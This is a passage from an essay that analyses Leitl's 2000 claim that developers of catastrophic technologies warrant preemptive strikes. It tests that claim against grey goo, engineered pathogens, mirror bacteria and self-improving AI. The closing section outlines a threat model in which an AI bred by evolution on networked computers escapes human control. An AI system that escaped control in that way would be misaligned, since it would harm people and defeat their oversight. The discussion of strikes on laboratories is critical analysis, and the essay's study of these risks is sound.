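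Another difference is that, for Bostrom, a vulnerability depends on the state of society as well as on the technology. It begins when someone discovers the dangerous method and ends when affordable protection arrives. The same invention could ruin one society but leave another largely unharmed because it has better policing or fewer people bent on destruction. If he is right, stopping the developer is only one way to remove the danger.

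One criticism of the 2019 version is that its low threshold overlooks some useful protections. A well-stocked refuge, with people in it who could rebuild society, would not prevent the deaths of 15% of humanity, so it would not make the world less vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, even though it might save the species from extinction. Leitl's dispersal test, unlike the 15% threshold, accounts for this difference.

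The hypothesis is also very hard to refute, since no run of harmless inventions could show that the urn holds no black ball. Bostrom called it an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false. Someone could accept all this and still not know whether a particular laboratory was about to draw a black ball.

### Research that only makes the danger possible

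Leitl's own interest, molecular circuitry (electronic components made of individual molecules), is an awkward case for all of these definitions. Brian Atkins told Leitl that he must have "serious cognitive dissonance", because his chosen field was exactly what might open Pandora's box. Atkins added that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis was just waiting for faster processors. Less than an hour later, Yudkowsky asked his question about nuking those laboratories.

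Leitl's own forecasts strengthened the objection. He held that if the available hardware stayed below a certain threshold, even provably optimal software could not take a machine beyond human scale. He also expected primitive molecular circuits within twenty years, and thought that the computer industry would need them after about 2014 to keep packing in components at the same rate. So one of the things that kept AI harmless, in his account, was a shortage of computing power, and his favourite field promised to end it. (He made an exception for the internet as a whole, which he thought already had enough.)

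Joy feared the same field for a related reason. He had stopped worrying about nanotechnology after physicists persuaded him that it might never work, but he started again in the summer of 1999, when he heard that molecular electronics had become practical. He expected molecular electronics to make a lot of money within the decade and to draw investment into every other kind of nanotechnology.

On October 4 Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was now disclaiming responsibility for what irresponsible people might do with the hardware. Leitl joked that he had been entrapped, then compared the hardware to recombinant DNA, which can cure or kill. Yudkowsky accepted the analogy but said the inventors of recombinant DNA were responsible for both uses. He added that people go ahead with new technologies because the good has almost always outweighed the bad.

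Neither argument is strong enough for this case. Yudkowsky's record of past successes is weak evidence about a technology that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record the failure. Bostrom similarly warned in 2002 against treating humanity's survival so far as proof that it is resilient. Leitl's analogy shows that a technique differs from its misuse, but not that one can safely leave alone the people who supply the last missing part.

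The analogy also fits genetics better than circuits. A cold virus altered to kill is a different object from a modified tomato, and a weapons laboratory differs from a seed company in its staff, precautions and products. Leitl could therefore draw a line within genetic engineering. Molecular circuitry has no such line, because a computer's owner could choose whether to run an upload or an AI long after the computer left the factory.

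Joy thought that nuclear technology had been reasonably easy to divide into civil and military uses, but that the new technologies were not. Bostrom was less sure that even nuclear technology could be divided this way. He wrote that a society could technically build reactors without ever building bombs, but that in practice it may be very hard to have one without the other.

One possible repair is to include enabling research only when a small group could manage every step that still separates it from catastrophe. By that standard, molecular circuits were outside the category in 2000, because nobody knew how to write the AI that would run on them. But if a programmer elsewhere later published that software, the circuits could enter the category and their makers could become targets, even though nothing had changed in their own laboratory. That would be a terrible basis for a missile strike,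 although a licensing authority could handle the change by revising its rules and giving notice.

Joy treated the question as one for his own conscience. He felt "very uncomfortable" that his work on computers might help build the technology that replaced humanity. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop working on more reliable software if he came to believe it would make the world worse, and that he could imagine that day coming. Leitl had demanded much more of other people but gave no sign of planning to give up molecular circuitry.

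Premise 1 therefore holds for finished weapons and for projects close to producing them, but not for whole fields of research.

### Five technologies compared

The table applies the conditions to Leitl's examples and to seed AI, assuming the technical claims about pathogens, replicators and AI are correct. Modified crops meet some of the conditions, since they reproduce and need no rare materials, but they fall outside the category because they cannot kill enough people.

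| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Genetically modified crops | Engineered pathogens | Molecular replicators | Seed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could kill all or most people | Billions, according to Leitl; Joy thought extinction possible and Bostrom could not rule it out | No | Possibly | Yes, if defences fail | Yes, if its goals are wrong |
| A small group could cause the catastrophe | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
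| Copies itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as software |
| Needs no rare materials or large plant | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once computers are powerful enough |
| Settlements off Earth would save the species | Yes | No threat to the species | Yes, with quarantine | Yes | No |
| Leitl's view | Outside | Outside | Inside, for weapons work | Inside, if the developer is credible | Inside, once it nears human level |

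## Self-replicating molecular machines

Leitl wrote that credible developers of grey goo "certainly qualify" for a preemptive strike, but he did not argue that anyone could make it, as Drexler had in 1986. Five months before the September exchange, Freitas (2000), a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, in which he tried to calculate how fast such a process could run and whether anyone could stop it. Some participants in the exchange knew his figures. Freitas thanked Bradbury and Yudkowsky for comments on earlier versions, and Finney wrote a critical review that May.

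### Drexler's argument

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined artificial organisms competing with natural ones. "Plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough "bacteria" that could digest anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". These machines would only need to be better than natural organisms at copying themselves, not intelligent or more valuable to people than a weed. Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start the disaster, and noted that people already had enough trouble controlling viruses and fruit flies.

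The speed comes from doubling. Drexler calculated in a later technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. A machine that copied itself at that rate would double 36 times in ten hours, and

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

so one machine would become about 69 billion. That is still a tiny amount of material. Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms, and at that size all 69 billion would together weigh about a tenth of a milligram. But 73 more doublings, which would take another 20 hours, would bring them to about 10¹⁵ kilograms, the most that Freitas thought the carbon in living things could supply. Drexler's "matter of days" was therefore a fair reading of the arithmetic, provided that every machine always found what it needed.

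### Food, fuel and waste heat

Freitas called the process "ecophagy", meaning the eating of an ecosystem, and asked what would slow it down. Drexler's designs were mostly carbon, which is scarce in rock but makes up about 23% of living matter by weight. Living things also provide much more energy than ordinary rock, so Freitas concluded that replicators would mine the biosphere for both carbon and fuel. Other elements might run short, depending on the design. The designs of the time used so much sulphur that waiting for it could make replication up to 41 times slower.

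Distance would also limit how fast replicators could spread. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need nearly a month to cover the Earth from a single point, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced points. Distance would therefore slow an accident in one laboratory much more than an attack by someone who could seed the whole planet first.

Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules if the designers made no special effort to save energy. The Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For any surface temperature the replicators could tolerate, Freitas could therefore calculate the shortest possible time for their last doubling:

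time = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

Here E is the heat released during that doubling, in joules, T is the average surface temperature in kelvins, and the last number is the heat arriving from the Sun, in watts. Without replicators, the model gives a surface temperature of about 8°C. These are some of his results, converted from seconds:

| Average surface temperature | At 100 MJ per kg | At 10 MJ per kg | At 0.1 MJ per kg |
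|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Each doubling releases twice as much heat as the one before, so the whole heat-limited stage takes about twice as long as the last doubling. At 27°C and 100 megajoules per kilogram, this comes to about seven months. Freitas's best-known figure is 20 months, for replicators that warm the Earth by only 4°C, about the smallest rise he thought climatologists would notice immediately. That figure seems to count only the last doubling. Including the earlier ones, as he did for the seven-month figure, would give more than three years.

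Robert Freitas argued that ecophagy, the consumption of the biosphere by self-replicating machines, would either be fast and give off enough heat for thermal sensors to detect, or be slow enough to leave time to respond.

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had lacked them, but did not believe his conclusion. Finney called the 20-month case absurd because it assumed an attempt to take over the biosphere unnoticed, when people would surely notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature. He also challenged the 100-megajoule figure. By Freitas's own account, plants fix carbon at about 38 megajoules per kilogram, so Freitas was assuming that replicators would be less efficient than vegetation. At 10 megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

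Freitas had partly anticipated this. No known design came near the lowest energy figures, and he expected a machine able to digest every kind of living matter to be complicated and therefore wasteful. That is plausible for early replicators, but this engineering forecast is less certain than the physical limit on how fast the Earth can shed heat. Even at 100 megajoules, replicators that made no attempt to hide and could work near the boiling point of water would need only about a month. The warning time also starts late, because replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds and were spread evenly through the biosphere could reach 50 million tonnes within two hours, before the heat limit began to slow them.

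### How early anyone would notice

Freitas also considered replicators that would multiply elsewhere before attacking life on land. "Gray plankton" would feed on methane and carbon dioxide on the sea floor. He calculated that existing instruments could detect their warmth once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the ocean's carbon supply. "Gray lichens" would build themselves from rock, powered by sunlight, and would take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

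"Gray dust" is much harder to reconcile with his claim that every scenario allows a timely response. These machines would float in the air, run on sunlight, and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. He estimated that the smallest practical version would have a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it shielding against ultraviolet light, and would replicate in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the dust would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days, which existing instruments could detect. It would cover the whole sky about three and a half hours later.

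Freitas proposed a net with mesh finer than the dust, carried by robots that could not copy themselves. A million launch sites, roughly one per town, would each release 88 kilograms of these robots. One sweep of the atmosphere would take 24 hours, so the net would arrive long after the sky had darkened. Freitas replied that the dust particles would by then shade one another and stop multiplying exponentially, so the defenders could catch up. He also hoped that better versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories would give an earlier alarm. But the plan fails unless somebody has built the robots and delivered them to a million sites before the dust appears.

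The hardest case was deliberate attack. A designer who wanted only to kill, not to convert living matter into machines, could have the replicators multiply quietly and then all turn destructive at once. Freitas calculated that about 40 grams of them inside a human body could kill in a second, while a milligram would take about 60 years. Defenders would therefore have to find them while they were still multiplying. He thought defenders had the advantage at this stage because they could prepare large forces in advance, did not have to replicate while fighting, and could wreck a complex machine with less effort than it takes to build one. Once the destruction began, only the advantage of preparation would fully remain.

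To protect all plants, animals and fungi in this way, he proposed about 10²¹ microscopic robots that would enter and inspect every cell in these organisms about once a year. Finney thought this exposed a flaw in the argument, because the defenders would have some of the most sophisticated nanotechnology imaginable while the attackers could not even match the efficiency of a leaf. Finney wrote that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" by the time anyone had developed such a system.

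### Active shields

Drexler proposed the general idea in 1986 under the name "active shield". Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, describe it as a network of devices, already in place, that can detect an attack and react to it. They consider this much more achievable than preventing every attack. In their version, machines would watch one another as well as everyone else, and would act physically against any machine that malfunctioned. The network would also hold what they call an effective monopoly of force, so they want its design to be public and want it deployed in many countries at once.

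That condition addresses the danger that whoever built a shield alone could suppress every rival. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called for the first developer of nanotechnology to stop all the others. A shield might also attack the wrong things. Joy objected to such defences in late 2000, in a reply to Freitas. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, favoured research on them but conceded that skilled attackers could turn one against itself, as in an autoimmune disease.

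An active shield needs nanotechnology at least as advanced as the weapons it opposes. Freitas and Merkle (2004) concluded from this, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might build defences. This argument depends on the assumption that a ban would fail. If a ban held for thirty years, nobody would need the shield during that time. Even if a ban leaked, the responsible research it prevented might have helped attackers as much as defenders, because both can use published designs and commercial machines.

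In 2000, Freitas had recommended a narrower ban, an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage on their own. He would have allowed software simulations to continue because he considered them essential preparation. He also wanted geostationary satellites to watch the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and a long research programme on defences. Direct sampling of land, sea and air would follow if the technology came closer. The moratorium is relinquishment in Joy's sense, but it would stop only a small part of nanotechnology.

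### Machines that cannot live in the wild

Freitas could afford to propose such a narrow ban because engineers already had ideas for replicators that could not forage. The Foresight Institute began drafting guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, with Drexler among the participants, and published version 3.7 for open review in 2000. The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The guidelines list several ways to achieve this:

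- Make the machine depend on an artificial fuel or a "vitamin", a component that does not exist in nature. If the machine escapes, it can make no more copies once its supply runs out.
- Keep the instructions somewhere else and broadcast them to the machine step by step, so that it stops when it loses the signal.
- Route the control signals through the whole device, so that a broken-off part cannot work alone.
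- Give the machine a date on which it stops working.
- If the machine has to carry its own blueprint, encrypt it so that any copying error scrambles the whole. A living cell can survive a small mutation and pass it on, but this machine could not.

Freitas and Merkle describe a system that combines the vitamin and broadcast approaches. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces assemble more arms, doubling in number repeatedly until the surfaces are full. The growth is exponential, as in the runaway replication Drexler feared, but the arms' parts, power and instructions all have to come from outside.

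The voluntary guidelines discouraged evolution inside a replicating manufacturing system, called for audit trails, and suggested cheaper insurance for companies that complied. Joy, who took part in a discussion of the draft in May 2000, suggested making insurance a requirement. The group did not endorse a treaty. It reasoned that a completely effective ban might avoid the danger, but one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. The group hoped that later versions of the guidelines would be specific enough to become law, with random inspections and stiff penalties.

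These safeguards protect against accidents and careless companies. Someone who wants a replicator to spread will leave out the vitamin. Jacobstein admitted in his 2006 revision that a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators that multiply in the natural environment, and in the worst case use them as a weapon of mass destruction.

### Drexler's revision of 2004

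By then Drexler no longer believed that manufacturing needed free-living replicators. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper "Safe exponential manufacturing". Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) explains that Drexler's early proposals relied on self-replication because they followed a biological model, and that his later work followed the model of a factory. Molecular tools fixed in place would join tiny blocks into larger ones, and other machines would keep combining those until they formed a product of useful size. The factory might fit on a desk. It could make the parts for another factory, so production could still grow exponentially, but no machine inside it could move about, live off natural materials, or work once removed.

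In 1986 it seemed that a small mistake could turn a useful replicator into a dangerous one. If Phoenix and Drexler were right, useful machines would have none of the abilities that make a replicator dangerous, and nobody would have a commercial reason to add them. Freitas had already written that replicators able to eat the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", though he made an exception for deliberate experiments in general-purpose artificial life. Toth-Fejel (2000), in *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, recalled that people in Silicon Valley who tried to think through a design for grey goo soon found it harder than they had expected.

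Drexler had his own reasons to play down the danger. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler 2004), he complained that talk of grey goo had set back research and public debate, and he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". Finney had suspected as early as 2000 that Foresight had made a political decision to minimise the threat. But Drexler wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication, and his paper with Phoenix held that building anything like a dangerous replicator "can and should be prohibited". He worried more about how people would choose to use the technology. Phoenix and Drexler thought that non-replicating weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment, so they saw military competition as the main danger.

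### Where the technology stands

No self-replicating molecular machine exists. Peterson and colleagues, in a paper whose latest references date from 2017, divide nanotechnology into four levels. The first includes chemical synthesis and biotechnology. The second is large molecules that assemble themselves with atomic precision, and the third is molecular systems that can make other things. They thought only the fourth, fast manufacturing with atomic precision, carried a substantial risk of catastrophe, and they put it decades away. Some researchers, including the chemist Richard Smalley in 2001, doubted that it was feasible at all.

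Forecasts in this field could be wrong in either direction. Jacobstein wrote in 2006 that molecular systems able to make other useful devices might take more than a decade to develop and mature, and two decades have passed. The estimate by Peterson and colleagues is nearly ten years old. As of October 2026, though, nobody has publicly demonstrated an artificial molecular machine that can gather raw materials in the wild and build a complete copy of itself.

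### A dangerous design and a harmless field

For molecular nanotechnology, premise 2 (that some research belongs to the Armageddon class) holds, if at all, only for replicators that carry their own instructions and can feed on natural materials. Research on factory components, or on replicators that depend on a vitamin, falls outside the class. This is a much better line than anyone could draw through molecular circuitry, because an engineer could tell from a replicator's design where its fuel and instructions came from.

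But the engineer would have to see the design first, and Freitas's satellites could not show it. They would find hot spots after the replicators had escaped, when destroying the laboratory would no longer stop the replicators. His calculations support building defences and inspecting laboratories, but they give an attacker almost no way to choose a target in time.

It is also unclear whether a small group could build a foraging replicator. If it takes the long, purposeful effort that Freitas described, the first builders would probably be states or large companies, and the technology would fall outside the category for the same reason hydrogen bombs do. So would the weapons that worried Phoenix and Drexler in 2004, as long as they required a national arms programme. That could change once desktop factories were common. Peterson and colleagues compare the problem to computer viruses such as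 Stuxnet, which took elite programmers to write but could be reused by much less skilled attackers once others had worked out how it functioned. A published design for a foraging replicator would meet all of Leitl's conditions when many people owned a machine that could build it. The developers would then be only a small part of the problem, because anyone with a copy of the design could take their place.

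## Engineered pathogens

Unlike molecular machines, microbes already forage and copy themselves, and biologists have been splicing their genes since the 1970s. If any research belonged to the Armageddon class in 2000, it was most likely the engineering of pathogens. Leitl worried about altered cold viruses in a weapons laboratory but not about modified crops. He mentioned "bioweapon extinction events" as if they were obviously possible, and nobody in the exchange seems to have challenged him. Finney counted five assumptions needed to get from an AI project to catastrophe, but made no such count for a virus.

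Leitl's example fits poorly with the condition that a small group could cause the disaster, because weapons laboratories usually belong to states. A disease may also kill a great many people without coming close to killing everyone.

### Whether a disease could kill everyone

An epidemic ends when the people carrying it no longer meet enough others to infect, and this normally happens before everyone has caught it. In the simplest textbook model, where people mix at random and nobody starts out immune,

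share who escape = e^(−R × share infected)

where R is the number of people whom an early case infects. If R is 3, about 6% of people escape. If R is 10, only about 1 in 22,000 do, but in a world of eight billion that is still some 360,000 people. Real populations are patchier than the model, and frightened people stay at home, so the true number would probably be higher. Survivors who crowded together for food or help would bring it down again.

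The disease would also have to kill nearly everyone it infected. Rabies comes close once symptoms appear, but people hardly ever give it to one another. Immune systems vary, and a few people can often resist what kills the rest. Some Europeans carry a gene variant that protects them against most strains of HIV. Pathogens can also become less deadly as they spread. When Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits in 1950, the virus at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because the rabbits they infected lived longer and so spread them for longer.

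People who live apart from others, or can arrange to, may also escape infection. In the influenza pandemic of 1918, Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population, while nearby American Samoa kept ships out and recorded no deaths. This defence depends on knowing that a disease is coming, so a long delay between infection and symptoms would weaken it. HIV had reached several continents before doctors described AIDS in 1981. But a long delay also gives doctors time to find a treatment for infected people who are still well, as they eventually did for HIV.

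Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously can reply that this evidence comes from natural diseases. Natural selection favours microbes that spread, whether or not they kill, while a malicious designer would want a microbe that does both. Biologists also blame a chytrid fungus, spread partly by the trade in live animals, for the extinction of dozens of amphibian species. And if a plague left only a few survivors, they might die later without farming and medicine.

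The amphibian fungus persists after its victims have become rare because it can also live in water and on species that tolerate it. A disease that passes only between people has no such reservoir, so it would have to be extreme in every respect at once to reach the last of them. On this evidence, an altered human virus might conceivably meet Leitl's October 2000 standard, the death of "all or most" people, though nobody has shown that one could. It would probably not cause extinction, his January 2001 standard.

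### The recombinant-DNA pause

Biologists had set a limit on research in this field, without force, long before Leitl set his. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after colleagues worried about what might happen if the modified bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain recombinant-DNA experiments until someone had assessed the hazards.

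About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with containment requirements that were stricter for experiments with greater suspected hazards. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, which is the same idea as the artificial "vitamin" in Foresight's guidelines for replicators. They judged a few experiments too dangerous to do for the time being. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* recounts how their statement became the blueprint for the guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

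Participants at Asilomar judged experiments by their conjectured harms, mainly infection or cancer spreading from a laboratory, and most of them wanted to do the experiments themselves. No one is known to have violated the pause, but it lasted only about seven months, and most of the scientists who waited were then allowed to proceed. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, as the feared accidents came to seem less likely.

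The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty against them but was secretly setting up a programme to develop them with the new genetics. The restraint therefore affected scientists who published their results but not Leitl's weapons laboratory.

In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on biohazards, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) set a deadline of October 19 for public responses. The NIH's summary of the changes (2026) lists disease agents, toxins and genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms "other than plants". If the draft is adopted, the American funding rules will distinguish crops from viruses much as Leitl did.

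### Bird flu and the funding bans

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that passed between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread from one person to another, and the teams wanted to know whether that could change. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. Flu researchers suspended this kind of work in January 2012, intending to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. During the pause, the board accepted revised versions of the papers, and the journals published both in 2012. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died, so the experiments fell well short of producing an Armageddon-class pathogen.

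After accidents at its own laboratories, the US government paused funding in October 2014 for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review, in which reviewers were to look for pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), two founding members of the government's biosecurity advisory board, recall that well-informed people on both sides of the debate often could not agree because weighing risks against benefits is a question of values.

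An executive order of May 2025 promised tighter rules within months. The deadlines passed without them, and in September the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) found indications that the NIH was still funding risky virology. The rules appeared in July 2026 in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that could, for example, make an agent more harmful or transmissible, help it resist treatment, or bring back an extinct one, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences".

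A surge in hospital admissions that impaired the health system would meet the policy's threshold for harm, whereas Leitl's threshold was at least three billion deaths. The policy's test of likelihood, however, is stricter than his followers might want. Research has the "potential" for a bad outcome only if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and the definition excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone might well fall outside the policy, although the argument for force relies on just this sort of case.

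Scientists who propose an experiment first assess it with a committee at their institution. A single federal body then reviews doubtful projects, and each year it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that projects are harmless. Offenders can lose federal research money for up to five years. Projects the NIH has already flagged stay paused until it issues its detailed requirements, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* puts implementation in mid-November.

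CIDRAP also reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the categories so broad that a ban would hamper the response to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Wain-Hobson is much more positive about the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). He reads it as prohibiting both the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments and the resurrection of the 1918 influenza virus, and he welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no list could cover everything.

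Restraint over research on enhanced pathogens has been intermittent, and since 2014 it has depended mainly on who funds the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the United States has no overarching law on laboratory biosafety, and that privately funded work mostly falls outside federal policy unless it involves certain listed agents. The 2026 policy requires institutions that take federal money to report dangerous work that others fund, but only encourages them to stop it.

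### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, all of this would be reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all the molecules would have to reverse at once.

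Some biologists used to want to create mirror life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls the enthusiasm for it in *Regenesis*, a book by George Church and Ed Regis, as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms and that no natural virus could infect. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who argued that nobody should create it. Others in the group had also aimed to create mirror bacteria in the long term, and most had at first doubted that the danger was great. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) became alarmed by the same property that had once made mirror life look safe.

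Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments show that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through the skin and gut lining, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got in by the same routes might keep multiplying until they killed the host. They might kill people, animals and plants without being adapted to any of them. Outside the body, the viruses that attack natural bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. They would have less usable food than natural bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues thought it would be enough.

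If so, mirror bacteria could spread like an invasive species and repeatedly infect people, crops and livestock. Amphibians faced the same problem on a smaller scale. The bacteria would not need to pass from person to person, so they would not die out as people became scarce. An island would be a poor refuge once its soil and animals carried them. Medicines might save some patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

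Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across "a substantial fraction" of plant and animal species, including humans, though they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They still rejected the Asilomar safeguard, because bacteria that depended on an artificial nutrient might escape that dependence through evolution or human error, and anyone who learned how to build the bacteria could leave the safeguard out.

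They also reversed the usual burden of proof. Unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, they wanted funders to refuse to support its creation and authorities not to permit it. They would also restrict certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. Imperiale and Casadevall reached a similar result by asking three questions about mirror organisms:

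- Is the work needed to protect humanity from a significant threat?
- Have people with suitable expertise weighed the benefits and risks?
- Can researchers minimise the risks?

They answered no to the first, because chemists can improve other ways of making useful mirror molecules. Experts had satisfied the second condition by holding meetings over a year and a half. The answer to the third was unclear, and even a remote chance of an escape mattered if one could threaten humanity's survival.

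### What has followed the warning

Germany's biological safety committee supported the main findings in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and hundreds of scientists, ethicists and security experts backed the call for safeguards at meetings in Asilomar and Paris. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the World Health Organization found few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophe. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum to set limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal funding. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that no binding global ban exists and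 that many of the restrictions do not apply to privately funded research.

Researchers have also not agreed how early to stop. The WHO reports that some think research should stop short of a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins. But a mirror ribosome could also make useful drugs, and mirror molecules already have medical uses, such as a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Leitl's molecular circuits pose a similar difficulty, but here the danger requires a complete, self-replicating organism, and regulators can at least identify that final step.

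A few doubts concern the danger itself. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that some researchers thought it imprudent to call for moratoriums so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible. Imperiale and Casadevall pointed out that some natural bacteria have capsules that contain right-handed amino acids and can provoke antibodies, so the immune system might have some defense against mirror life. They also raised the possibility, while acknowledging that they had no evidence for it, that mirror microbes already live on Earth undetected, in which case the biosphere may be able to cope with them.

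More research may not settle how dangerous mirror life would be. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British expert meeting: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". Scientists can test mirror molecules against immune cells, but they could learn how well a mirror bacterium would compete in a forest or an ocean only from a living one.

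The restraint has held so far, with no reported attempt to complete a mirror organism, but it has hardly been tested. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away, so the researchers who gave up the goal could not yet have achieved it. James Smith, another of the 38, estimated 10 to 30 years in a message to a Tokyo symposium, which *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes. Related work continues, with the approval of the people who gave the warning. The Straits Times reports that earlier in 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could grow and divide for a few generations. The cell had ordinary handedness, and the team did not claim to have made life. The same article cites Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could bring mirror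 bacteria much closer.

### How well mirror bacteria fit the category

If Adamala and colleagues are right about the biology, mirror bacteria meet Leitl's conditions on deaths, self-copying and irreversibility better than his altered cold virus does. They are also a stronger candidate than grey goo, because ordinary bacteria already show that something of that size can feed and copy itself in the wild. They somewhat resemble the tough artificial "bacteria" that Drexler imagined in 1986, but are made of familiar chemistry.

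The condition about small groups is harder to meet. Building the first mirror bacterium would take large investments and major technical advances, so the developer would probably be a big laboratory or a national programme. But costs could fall, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warns that this would allow a wider range of people to try. A single laboratory that succeeded might also count as a small group, if an accident there released bacteria that nobody could contain.

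So in biology, the best support for premise 2, that some existing or foreseeable research belongs to the class, comes from mirror life, which nobody appears to be trying to make. Work on enhanced viruses continues, but the case that it could kill most of humanity is weaker. Attacking the laboratories that hoped to make mirror life before 2024 would also have meant attacking some of the scientists who later helped to work out why it was dangerous and warned everyone else.

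## Recursively self-improving AI

Regulators can name the step that would make mirror bacteria research dangerous. Leitl ranked runaway AI above grey goo, but he found it much harder to name such a step for AI because he expected the dangerous program to come out of a process that nobody fully controlled. He described that process in scattered posts in autumn 2000, and most fully in May 2001.

### Breeding a mind

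Leitl argued in 2001 that hardware improves much faster than people's ability to write software. As a result, computers everywhere run bloated, buggy programs that use only a fraction of their capacity, and molecular electronics and faster networks would widen the gap. In this scenario, somebody would then find a way to let programs evolve on the idle capacity, breed the core of an AI, and release it into the network, deliberately or by accident. People would soon lose control and might die shortly afterwards as a "side effect of the new ecology's metabolism", without any hostility from the AI.

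Leitl did not think anyone could write such a mind by hand. On September 6, 2000, he joked about entering the standard command to build a program named "SI" (superintelligence) and getting an error message that no rule existed for making it. He thought the only two routes to robust AI were copying how a brain develops and breeding a program with an evolutionary algorithm.

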